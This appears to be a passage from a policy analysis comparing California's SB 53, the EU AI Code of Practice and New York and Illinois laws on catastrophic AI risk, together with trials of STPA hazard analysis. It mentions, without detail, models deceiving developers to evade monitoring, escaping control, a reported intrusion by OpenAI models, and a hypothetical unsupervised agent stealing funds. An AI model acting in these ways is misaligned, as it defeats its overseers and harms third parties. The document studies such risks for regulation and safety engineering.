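Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer will contribute materially to large-scale harm by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth more than $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

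The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
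- evades the control of its developer or user.

Theft includes theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property through a lie.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard the risk from a chatbot repeating a chemistry textbook, but not from a chatbot repeating what only a competitor's chatbot provides. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

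Three of the Code's four specified risks have a rough counterpart in SB 53, but harmful manipulation has none. SB 53's cyber entry is also narrower than the Code's. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the entry because the hacker is supervising the model. The entry might cover the attack if the hacker instead set an AI agent loose and stopped watching. The Code's definition of cyber offence covers both cases.

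In one respect, California's list is closer to engineering practice than the company lists McDermid and colleagues criticised. Its entries describe what a model does in a particular incident, so they resemble hazardous events more than general abilities.

### What a large developer's framework must describe

Section 22757.12 requires a large developer to publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, wording that leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

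The most important requirement for identifying hazards is that the developer describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may have several tiers. The Act doesn't specify which capabilities they must cover or at what level, so one developer could set its threshold for cyberattacks much higher than another's. The developer must also explain how it uses these assessments to choose safeguards, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

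The developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Act names no standard, and industry consensus is a lower bar than the Code's "state of the art". A California developer that relies on expert workshops could point out that its competitors do the same.

The framework must address the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. It seems a developer could comply while using very few. When it releases a model, its transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but the developer could truthfully report that none were.

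The remaining topics include security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), responses to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

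A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

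A company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

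The developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of this risk, so the office learns about the dangers the developer decided to assess. The Act gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment or to reject one that leaves something out.

Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

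- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test intended to provoke such behaviour.

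A single injury is enough for an event involving model weights or loss of control to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, although the office does not have to review their reports. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised information about incidents each year.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI made the request after its own models carried out an intrusion that did not trigger California's disclosure rules. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would extend the law to an earlier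 stage of development, but it would add another named danger rather than require developers to look for unfamiliar ones.

### Whether the list is closed

The definition begins with "means", which lawyers normally take to introduce a complete definition, and its list of three kinds of conduct contains no phrase such as "or similar conduct". The California Legislature did not introduce the list with "including", although it used that more open wording elsewhere. The second entry covers theft, "including theft by false pretense", and the framework must cover risks from internal use, "including" those from a model that circumvents oversight.

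The developer's duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk." The law defines a framework as protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The thresholds concern capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the summaries for the Office of Emergency Services concern catastrophic risk from internal use. If a developer discovered a danger that could kill thousands of people in a way the definition does not cover, these provisions would not require the developer to mention it.

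Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both the specified scale of harm and one of three listed kinds of conduct. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* may lead some readers to think the law is broader. That explainer lists the casualty and damage figures alongside the kinds of conduct, as though any one item were enough. On that reading, every foreseeable route to mass casualties would count, and developers would have good reason to search widely. The statute's list of framework topics also uses "identify" for dangerous capabilities and critical safety incidents, not for new kinds of risk, whereas the explainer describes frameworks as covering how developers identify catastrophic risks.

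The law has some flexibility. Developers can change their thresholds, standards bodies can publish better methods, and the state can learn of unexpected problems from incident reports. The provision on stolen or altered weights doesn't require any of the three kinds of conduct, so a report under it could reveal an unlisted danger, but only after someone had been hurt.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the list of named risks. Only the Legislature can change that definition, and it has set no date for doing so.

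### Arguments for a broader reading

The best argument for a broader reading starts with the third entry, evading the control of a developer or user. The Act doesn't define evasion. If evasion includes anything a model does that its user did not want, almost any malfunction would qualify, and developers would have to consider every malfunction that could kill more than 50 people. The Legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, and a clause at the end of the Act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

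This argument stretches the word "evading" too far. Evading control means getting around it, and a model can make a mistake while entirely under control. The examples in the findings are also close to the listed conduct: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. If a court did accept the argument, the third entry would cover more, but developers would still have no duty to follow a search process like the one in Measure 2.1.

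The Legislature can't have intended the words "arising from a single incident" and the list that follows to apply only to property damage, because help with a biological weapon, murder and assault would then matter only for the property they damaged. The grammar could support that reading, since the phrase comes straight after the property figure and courts sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the words just before it. Under that reading, any foreseeable way for a model to kill more than 50 people would be a catastrophic risk, even if it wasn't on the list.

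The provision on standards might be more useful to safety engineers. ISO 31000 calls for identifying risks systematically, and a developer that commits to the standard in its framework must comply with that framework. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer skipped risk identification. However, developers choose which standards to adopt, and because the framework is about catastrophic risks, they could look only for the three kinds of conduct. A developer that promised to look further would face a legal risk that competitors who promise less avoid.

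### Two test cases

Suppose engineers at an electricity company use a frontier model to write software for the equipment that protects its transformers. They review the code but miss an error, and the transformers later burn out, causing $2 billion in damage.

The damage comes from a single incident and is well above the statutory figure, but the model hasn't done anything on the list. It didn't help with a weapon, and a coding mistake is neither an escape from control nor a cyberattack. The failure would probably still fall outside the list if it had killed 200 people and nobody had reviewed the code, because the list includes murder but not manslaughter, and a careless mistake that causes death is ordinarily manslaughter at most.

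A signatory to the Code would at least have to draw on "major accidents" as an example when compiling candidate risks, although it might later decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer following only SB 53 could leave the risk out of its framework without giving a reason. It could do the same with emotional reliance on a chatbot, which is even further from SB 53's definition because the harm builds up over months rather than coming from a single incident.

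Suppose a business gives an AI agent access to its accounts and leaves it unsupervised. The agent breaks into a supplier's payment system and takes $40 million. This is a cyberattack, and it would be theft if a human had done it. But nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk has materialised. The developer would have to report the event only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way that the fourth kind of critical safety incident requires.

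The developer can't ignore the theft altogether, because the statutory figures apply to the harm a risk could cause, not just harm that has already occurred. If the same ability could foreseeably lead to a theft of more than $1 billion, the risk may be catastrophic, and the developer's thresholds should cover it. An engineer would record the smaller theft as a near miss. The Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they compile candidate risks, but SB 53 does not.

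The Act also leaves unclear how to count repeated thefts, because it doesn't define "incident". Fifty thefts of $40 million each would total $2 billion. A court might treat them as a single incident if 50 copies of the agent carried them out in a coordinated attack, but it would be less likely to do so if unconnected agents had stolen the money over a year. Feakins and colleagues worry about small harms that add up in this way, and the single-incident condition excludes many of them.

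### The four questions applied to SB 53

SB 53 lists the kinds of harm but leaves developers to choose which capabilities to treat as warning signs. Anyone can read the published thresholds, but no official has to approve them. The Attorney General can take action against a large developer that omits a required topic or breaks its own framework. Penalising a developer that followed its framework but chose its thresholds badly would be much harder.

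In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard this reliance on developers as part of the law's design. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Such verification could expose a false claim about a listed risk, but it would be less useful for finding a hazard that no company had made a claim about.

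SB 53 prescribes no method for identifying hazards, and developers need not keep a record of those they considered and rejected. The word "foreseeable" gives them a reason to examine the listed risks thoroughly. Courts usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have anticipated, so a developer can't escape the definition simply by failing to think of a hazard. A team could use STPA to look for unfamiliar ways an agent might steal $1 billion, but holding a workshop instead would not in itself break the law.

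Some parts of SB 53 cover more than the model itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes how a company develops, stores and uses a model, and the company's framework must address internal use and the security of model weights. But every item on the law's list of risks is something the model itself does. A faulty update that reaches every customer at once, an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, could cost billions of dollars without the model doing anything on that list.

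Most of the law's checks come at the end of development or afterwards. Developers describe how they review risks before release or extensive internal use, then send regular summaries about internal use and review the framework each year. They don't have to identify hazards while choosing training data or a design. They also set their own criteria for updating the framework, whereas the Code lists events that can require a new assessment.

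### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined severe harm differently. The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, three kinds of conduct and exclusions as SB 53.

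New York and California require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which leaves less room for a vague answer than California's word "approaches". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nonetheless describes the two states' framework requirements as identical.

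Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. Most of the law's provisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes the main difference, which is that large developers must undergo an independent audit every year. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, directed auditors to check whether a developer had substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules. Under those terms, an auditor could find that a company had ignored its own thresholds but would have no duty to look for hazards missing from the statutory list.

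That version of the Illinois bill also required the state's emergency management agency to recommend any updates to the law in an annual report. New York gives the same task to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, starting in 2028. The office can recommend changes to the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's yearly review does not cover.

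## How the lists were drawn up

The final texts leave it unclear how strictly the Code's drafters meant the word "specific", and whether California's legislators closed their list on purpose. Earlier versions of both texts help answer these questions and show how the drafters and legislators chose which risks to name.

### The first draft of the Code

Recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation of the law, gives examples of systemic risk. They include CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, but also harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. According to the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, later used both points against the Code's drafters in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice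 Misses the Mark* (2025).

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They chaired or vice-chaired four working groups. One of them was Rishi Bommasani. Bloomfield and Rushby had contrasted his 2021 survey with the companies' narrower set of dangers, but he worked on transparency and copyright rather than the list of risks.

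The first draft of the EU Code came out on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). *EU's draft AI code*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, lists the draft's six types of systemic risk as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters included automated research because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results.

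Participants had two weeks to comment. In its official survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office asked which risks the drafters should add and how they should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Respondents had 500 characters for each answer about the list of risks, compared with 2,000 for each answer about copyright, although they could also upload documents. The AI Office received 354 submissions and promised to keep them confidential, so the public record of objections depends on what respondents chose to publish.

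### Speculative and documented harms

CDT Europe, one respondent that did publish its comments, thought the drafters had their priorities backwards. Its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) found little evidence that current or imminent models made cyber or CBRN attacks much more likely than existing technology did, and considered loss of control too vaguely defined to evaluate. The drafters listed discrimination last, even though many studies had found bias in models already on the market.

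CDT Europe also wanted a broader entry on discrimination. The draft covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination", and CDT Europe feared that the words "large-scale" would lead developers to neglect small minorities. It thought "illegal" was a poor limit because it was not yet clear how discrimination law applied to these models. It proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also asked the drafters to add sexual abuse material, intimate images, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. Finally, it asked them either to rank the risks from least to most speculative or to state that the order had no significance.

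CDT Europe's argument from evidence was strong for discrimination. It is now weaker for cyber offence, because OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion that led the company to ask for changes to SB 53. Naming only well-documented harms also conflicts with the purpose of hazard analysis, which is to find dangers before they hurt anyone.

CDT Europe wanted risks added to the list. It also asked for narrower definitions of several risks already there, because safeguards against them could restrict free expression. Broad definitions could cover political campaigning, which aims to persuade people, and vaccine research, which can look much like weapons research.

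### How the drafters chose

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) reduced the compulsory risks to five. The drafters moved automated AI research into a wider compulsory entry, "loss of human oversight". They kept discrimination and both qualifiers that CDT Europe disliked, but excluded deliberate misuse of a model to discriminate.

Signatories had to consider a separate list of risks when looking for others. It included privacy, surveillance, sexual abuse material, intimate images, major accidents, malfunctions and "single points of failures" caused by widespread reliance on a few models. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a faulty update would have fitted on this list.

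The December draft is also the best evidence of how the lists were drawn up, because the drafters published the considerations they had used to choose the compulsory risks. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it spreads quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to repair or can be caused on a large scale by a small group. The remaining considerations were practical ones, namely whether the risk was recognised in major international reports and agreements, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least part of it could be assessed.

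This is more explanation than Bloomfield and Rushby found behind the Seoul commitments. But the drafters had a method only for choosing among known risks. Their practical considerations would have counted against a hazard that no international body had mentioned and nobody had tried to measure, however serious it was. They also favoured dangers that AI companies were already testing for, which may help explain why the final four risks resemble OpenAI's earlier list.

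The drafters accepted one point close to the engineers' criticism. They clarified that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves, but that signatories should consider them when analysing risks. McDermid and colleagues had objected to Google DeepMind's early list for much the same reason.

In a note in the December draft, the AI Office said that the list might fit better in its own guidelines than in the Code, because every provider has to apply the Act's concept of systemic risk in the same way, whether or not it signs the Code. The list stayed in the Code in the end.

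### Discrimination leaves the compulsory list

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the compulsory risks. The draft listed four compulsory risks, the same four as the final Code. Automated AI research remained as part of one of them, which the drafters changed back to its original name, "loss of control", after stakeholders told them that it was clearer. "Non-discrimination" became an example in a separate appendix of risks "for potential consideration".

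The chairs said they had removed risks to focus the list on those specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they believed other laws dealt better with some of the serious risks they took out. They mentioned the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

CDT replied a week later that these laws leave large gaps. The AI Act's rules on systems depend on what a system is for, so a product built on one of the most advanced models may face no extra duties. Even the maker of a high-risk product must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, which may not help if bias comes from the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital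 Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to some models, but regulators have to decide which ones case by case.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that other laws are enough. The laws the chairs mentioned mostly apply to parties other than the model's developer, which is often the only company that can correct a fault that every product built on the model inherits.

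The chairs had a stronger argument in the Act's definition, which contains the word "specific" and which they could not change. CDT argued that the most advanced models greatly amplify existing harms through their reach, and that this should be enough. It also cited research showing that larger language models can become more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understand the dialect better. That research is good evidence that some bias grows with capability, but it does not show that the bias appears only in the most advanced models, so it might not satisfy a strict reading of "specific".

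CDT overstated its case in places. The draft's appendix of other risks included "risk to the environment", although CDT complained that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether. CDT was also wrong to call the risks in that appendix optional. A signatory had to select any further systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee its model posing, provided that the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters were partly to blame for the confusion, because their explanatory note described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

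One of CDT's less prominent complaints is close to the engineers' objection. The March draft required outside assessors to examine the risks that the company had identified, but did not require them to check whether it had missed any.

### How the search became compulsory

The table compares the four versions of the Code.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks mentioned | What signatories had to do about other risks |
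|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | The list was not exhaustive | Carry out risk identification, including a step for "determining risks" |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination, loss of human oversight (including automated AI research) | Infrastructure and reliability, fundamental rights, and any other large-scale harm | Consider these risks when identifying additional systemic risks |
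| March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control (including automated AI research) | Health, safety and public security; fundamental rights; society as a whole | Select any that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| July 2025 | The same four | Five types of risk, with about a dozen examples | Compile a list of possible risks, analyse them and decide which are systemic |

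Under the March draft, a company that could not reasonably foresee any other systemic risk had no further risks to select. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the final Code requires a signatory to compile a list of possible risks from the types in Appendix 1.1 before it can decide that none of them is systemic. This partly answers CDT's objection, because a signatory now has to draw on discrimination as an example when it compiles the list.

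The final Code also added public mental health and concentration of power as examples, neither of which was in the March appendix. The March text would have given an employee less basis for raising a concern about emotional reliance on a chatbot.

In March, the drafters said they did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of great uncertainty. They therefore meant the compulsory risks to be a minimum and expected companies to add others.

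The drafters' treatment of the word "specific" gives less reason to expect that companies will add many risks. In December, they encouraged signatories to consider, among other things, whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The March draft required every additional risk to meet this condition. The chairs had also just removed discrimination from the compulsory list, partly on this ground. A signatory that now considers discrimination and rejects it as insufficiently specific is applying much the same reasoning as the drafters.

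The drafting record thus supports the strict reading of "specific". It does not settle the matter, because the word comes from the Act and the Court of Justice does not have to read the Act as the chairs did.

### California's vetoed bill

California legislators began with a more open list. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, defined four kinds of "critical harm". The first three were mass casualties from CBRN weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The fourth was a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

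That clause would have given developers a reason to look beyond the named dangers. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If faulty code written by a model could foreseeably burn out a city's transformers and cause $2 billion in damage, a developer could not have dismissed the risk merely because it was not a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime. But the bill set out no procedure for finding such risks, and developers might have disagreed about what counted as comparable.

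SB 1047 also provided for more outside scrutiny. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and required developers to hire independent auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, complaining that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and covered them whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Safety engineers similarly insist on studying a system where people use it. SB 53 does not address this complaint, since it too applies to the largest models whatever their use. The passages of Newsom's veto message that the committee quotes contain no objection to the residual clause.

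### The reasons behind SB 53's list

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on regulating frontier models. They recommended focusing on marginal risk, the risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

The Assembly committee used this idea to explain SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A search engine might help someone learn which pathogens are deadliest, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. A large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now find weaknesses and write the malware. The committee thought every kind of conduct on the list would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

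This is a sensible reason for including those three, but it does not explain why the list stops there. The committee's own analysis describes many other dangers. It draws largely on the International AI Safety Report, which has three broad categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The other dangers include biased and unreliable models, disruption of the labour market, and hospitals and banks that all depend on one flawed model. The committee also warns that people who form intimate bonds with chatbots designed to keep them engaged could be easy to influence. Legislators who read the analysis would have known that SB 53 left these dangers out.

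### The amendments to SB 53

SB 53 became narrower further along in the legislature. The committee approved an earlier version by ten votes to none, and legislators then amended the bill on 5 September 2025 to address its opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

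One amendment merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The committee lists this among changes that narrowed and refined the bill's terms, but combining two definitions need not exclude any harm, and the committee identifies none that this change excluded. New exceptions, including those for publicly available information and lawful federal government activity, narrowed the terms more clearly.

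Other amendments reduced outside scrutiny. Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that had caused harm, so developers would have to report fewer near misses to the state. They also removed the Attorney General's power to issue regulations changing which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology would make recommendations instead.

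The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also supports applying the single-incident condition and the closed list of conduct to deaths as well as property damage, although the grammar of the enacted definition might allow them to apply only to property damage. The committee lists deaths and property damage together, then explains that "such harm" must arise from an incident involving one of the three kinds of conduct. A committee analysis is not law, but California courts often consult such documents when a statute is ambiguous.

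### Whether the two jurisdictions moved apart

The EU and California both shortened their lists of named risks for related reasons. The Code's chairs wanted risks specific to the most advanced models, while California's advisers wanted risks that went beyond those of earlier technology. Both tests tend to exclude familiar harms that AI makes more common, such as discrimination and fraud. An aircraft engineer would not apply either test, because fire is still a hazard on a new aircraft even though it was also a hazard on older ones.

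The Code's drafters and California's legislators moved in opposite directions on identifying risks beyond those named. The drafters turned a list of extra risks to consider into a process that every signatory must carry out. The legislators included a residual clause in SB 1047 but passed SB 53 without one. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Code's drafters also made it easier for a company to reject the risks it finds.

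## What trials of systematic hazard analysis have found

Neither the Code nor SB 53 prescribes a method for companies that want to look for risks beyond the named ones. Several of the safety engineers favour STPA, a hazard-analysis method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and defence. Researchers have tried it on several AI systems, and Google has taught it to its software engineers since 2021.

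### The four stages

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA in four stages, using terms that suit AI. The stages are easiest to follow with an example, such as the chatbot whose users might become emotionally dependent on it.

Analysts begin by agreeing on the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. A loss is harm to anything a stakeholder values, so it need not be physical. The analysts then identify hazards and draw a system boundary around whatever the company can control. In Rismani and colleagues' example, builders repairing a roof can fence its edge but not the neighbour's. For the chatbot, the loss might be serious harm to a user's mental health. The hazard would be a state in which a user relies on the chatbot instead of other people and their mental health is getting worse. The company controls the model, the app and its own staff, but not the user's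 friends or the local health service.

At the second stage, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It sends control actions to the process it controls, receives feedback, and relies on a "process model", a representation of the process's current state. In the example, a policy team writes rules on when to refer users to human help. The chatbot applies those rules, and its feedback is what users type. A separate product team adjusts the app and tracks how many hours people spend on it. Even this rough sketch shows an obvious gap, because nobody tells the policy team what happened to the users the chatbot referred.

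The third stage is to work out how each control action could lead to a hazard. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), which describes how the company's site reliability engineers adopted STPA, lists four ways this can happen. The table applies them to the action "refer the user to human help".

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is absent | The chatbot never suggests help to a user who has stopped seeing friends and is more distressed each week |
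| The action is wrong | The chatbot recommends a helpline that deals with a different problem |
| The action comes at the wrong time | The chatbot suggests help after several months, when the user has lost touch with people who might have provided it |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The chatbot suggests help once, the user declines, and it never raises the subject again |

In the fourth stage, analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. Falzone and Sloss tell them to examine the controller, the feedback it receives, the path its action takes to the process, and the process itself.

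Several scenarios could lead to a late or ineffective referral. The chatbot's rules might cover a sudden crisis but not a slow withdrawal from other people. The chatbot might have no record of earlier conversations, even though the product team has figures showing that the user spends six hours a night in the app. A companion app made by another firm might display the referral where few people notice it. Or the user might ring the recommended service and join a three-month waiting list. Analysts turn such scenarios into safety requirements, such as requiring that whoever sets the referral rules be told about changes in use over time.

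### The same risk on a list

A company following the Code's appendices might start from "public mental health", list "emotional reliance" as a candidate risk, and note sources such as the number of users and the level of human oversight. A manager could see from this that the subject deserved attention, but not that referrals come late because one team's figures never reach another. The STPA results identify a particular fault and the people who could correct it. They also record that the analysts considered late referrals, so a reviewer can check whether they overlooked some other control action, such as ending a session.

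But the STPA example began with mental health already on the list of losses. Analysts who had listed only losses of data and money could have completed all four stages without identifying emotional reliance. The Code's lists are therefore quite a good source of losses, but a poor substitute for analysing how those losses could happen.

A Google project with a bank's conversational agent shows how much depends on this first choice. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (Niño, 2026) describes using STPA to decide which faults to introduce deliberately when testing the agent. The three hazards were a privacy breach, financial loss and loss of service. None concerned the wellbeing of customers, such as someone in serious debt who turns to the agent in distress. That scope may have been sensible for a bank's software project, but nothing in the later stages would have revealed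 the customer's distress.

### A generic AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the trial that bears most directly on the Code and SB 53. It studies a generic frontier developer that uses an AI coding agent internally, and treats the whole company as the system to be analysed. It bases its description of the company on safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and legislation, including SB 53 and the Code.

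They chose STPA and two related methods over the older methods they considered. HAZOP, in their view, needs a process with well-defined parts, each with a clear purpose. Fault trees trace an accident back to the failure of particular parts, but people might lose control of an AI system gradually, with no identifiable failure. Estimating probabilities was also impractical because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

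Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is for systems that exist only as a written plan. Analysts check whether the plan assigns every safety responsibility, whether each controller gets the feedback it needs, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from their sources and found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent.

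The public documents described technical controls in some detail but had much less about who governs them. Carlucci and colleagues could find no named person or team responsible for four activities:

- maintaining the policies on access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and preparing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing or restricting a model;
- reporting incidents.

Outsiders may be unable to find out who makes a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, even though SB 53 requires the developer to summarise them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have given someone the job without saying so publicly, so their finding shows a gap in what outsiders can check, not that any company has broken the law. The gap may be larger at individual companies, because a document compiled from several companies' publications can be more complete than any one company's own.

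The analysis also found that the public documents identified an officer who could approve wider internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could narrow that use again. This is better evidence for the method than the missing risk assessor, which a lawyer with a checklist of SB 53's duties could probably have found. An analyst who checks who can grant and who can withdraw each permission will notice this second gap, but the lawyer probably wouldn't.

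In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the abilities of the model in use. In one scenario, the people overseeing a model correctly decide to stop it, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that their order comes too late. Nobody has made a mistake and no equipment has failed. A test of the model's abilities would not have revealed the problem.

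A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), was used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. For example, a company might grant exceptions to its access rules one at a time, each for a good reason, while the same few reviewers handle more and more code. Together, these changes weaken oversight. A company might also replace a model overnight without updating the safeguards set for the old one.

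FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They don't claim that this kind of drift is happening at any company. They also report discarding two patterns, which makes the remaining findings more credible. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators collect figures at regular intervals, in addition to descriptions of safeguards. Examples of these figures include how many exceptions to the rules a company has granted, how old those exceptions are, and how much code each reviewer handles. An auditor would see the full figures in confidence, and the public would see a summary. The researchers note that current regulation generally does not require such disclosure.

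### Other AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems in medicine and creative work. One was a linear regression algorithm being developed in the Netherlands to predict sepsis in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the third used a model that turns text into images. They found that STPA's main steps needed only a few changes to work for these systems. They then wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety, and revised it after four people tried an early draft.

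Rismani and colleagues say STPA helps analysts find harms that build up from several small problems, take account of social causes, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards. These benefits would all matter for emotional reliance, which tends to build up over time and depends partly on a user's circumstances. But they drew their conclusions by reflecting on their own analyses. They show that trained researchers can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, but not that it finds hazards other methods miss.

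Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside a company and concluded that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. However, he took his hazards from an existing threat model.

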